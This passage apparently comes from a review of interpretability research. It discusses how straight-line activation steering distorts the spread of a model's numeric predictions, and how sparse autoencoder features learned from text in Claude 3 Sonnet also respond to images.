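Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a subtler fault in straight-line steering. They gave Llama 3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions for the next number came to match that distribution. They then steered activations from lists with a mean of 300 toward those from lists with a mean of 700, aiming for a mean of 500. Steering in a straight line produced the right mean but made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along the curve kept the standard deviation close to the original 100.

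An even mixture of the two endpoint distributions would have a similar fault, with a mean of 500 but a standard deviation of about 224. Someone who checked only the mean would have called the straight-line steering a success. Someone who uses a judge model to score only the intended trait could miss a side effect in the same way.

Both studies concern concepts with a known order, and Sarfati and colleagues caution that their results are limited to numbers. The curve from "calm" to "desperate" is not obvious, and a single curve may not be enough. The two teams also share members with each other and with the team that described the basins, so replication by others would be valuable.

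### Features that carry over from text to images

Against all these reasons for caution, a direction learned from one kind of input sometimes works on a very different kind. The clearest example comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of learned directions:

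*a(x)* ≈ *b* + *f₁(x)d₁* + *f₂(x)d₂* + …

Here *b* is a constant vector, each *dᵢ* is a direction and each non-negative *fᵢ(x)* is how strongly feature *i* is active. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total activity of the features, so only a few are active at once. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The researchers label features only after training, by looking at what activates them.

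The features were learned from text alone, but one that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of it, and many others responded to the same concept in both text and images. The labels still fitted on pictures, which are far outside the training distribution. Steering with the features also changed the model's behaviour in ways that matched the labels.

Whether a direction found with text also works on images depends on the model as much as on the method. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, and its middle layer evidently represents a picture of a bridge and a description of one in similar ways, so the direction found with text was one the model already used for images. If a model represents two kinds of input separately, there is no reason to expect a direction found with one to work on the other.

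The images and texts in these examples also resemble inputs the model is meant to handle, so they don't test generated stimuli. Templeton and colleagues chose the features they examined most closely because they were easy to interpret, and they acknowledge having no rigorous way to check whether features capture the model's computations. The autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Still, the bridge feature's definition held far outside the data that produced it, which the researchers could establish only by showing the model pictures.
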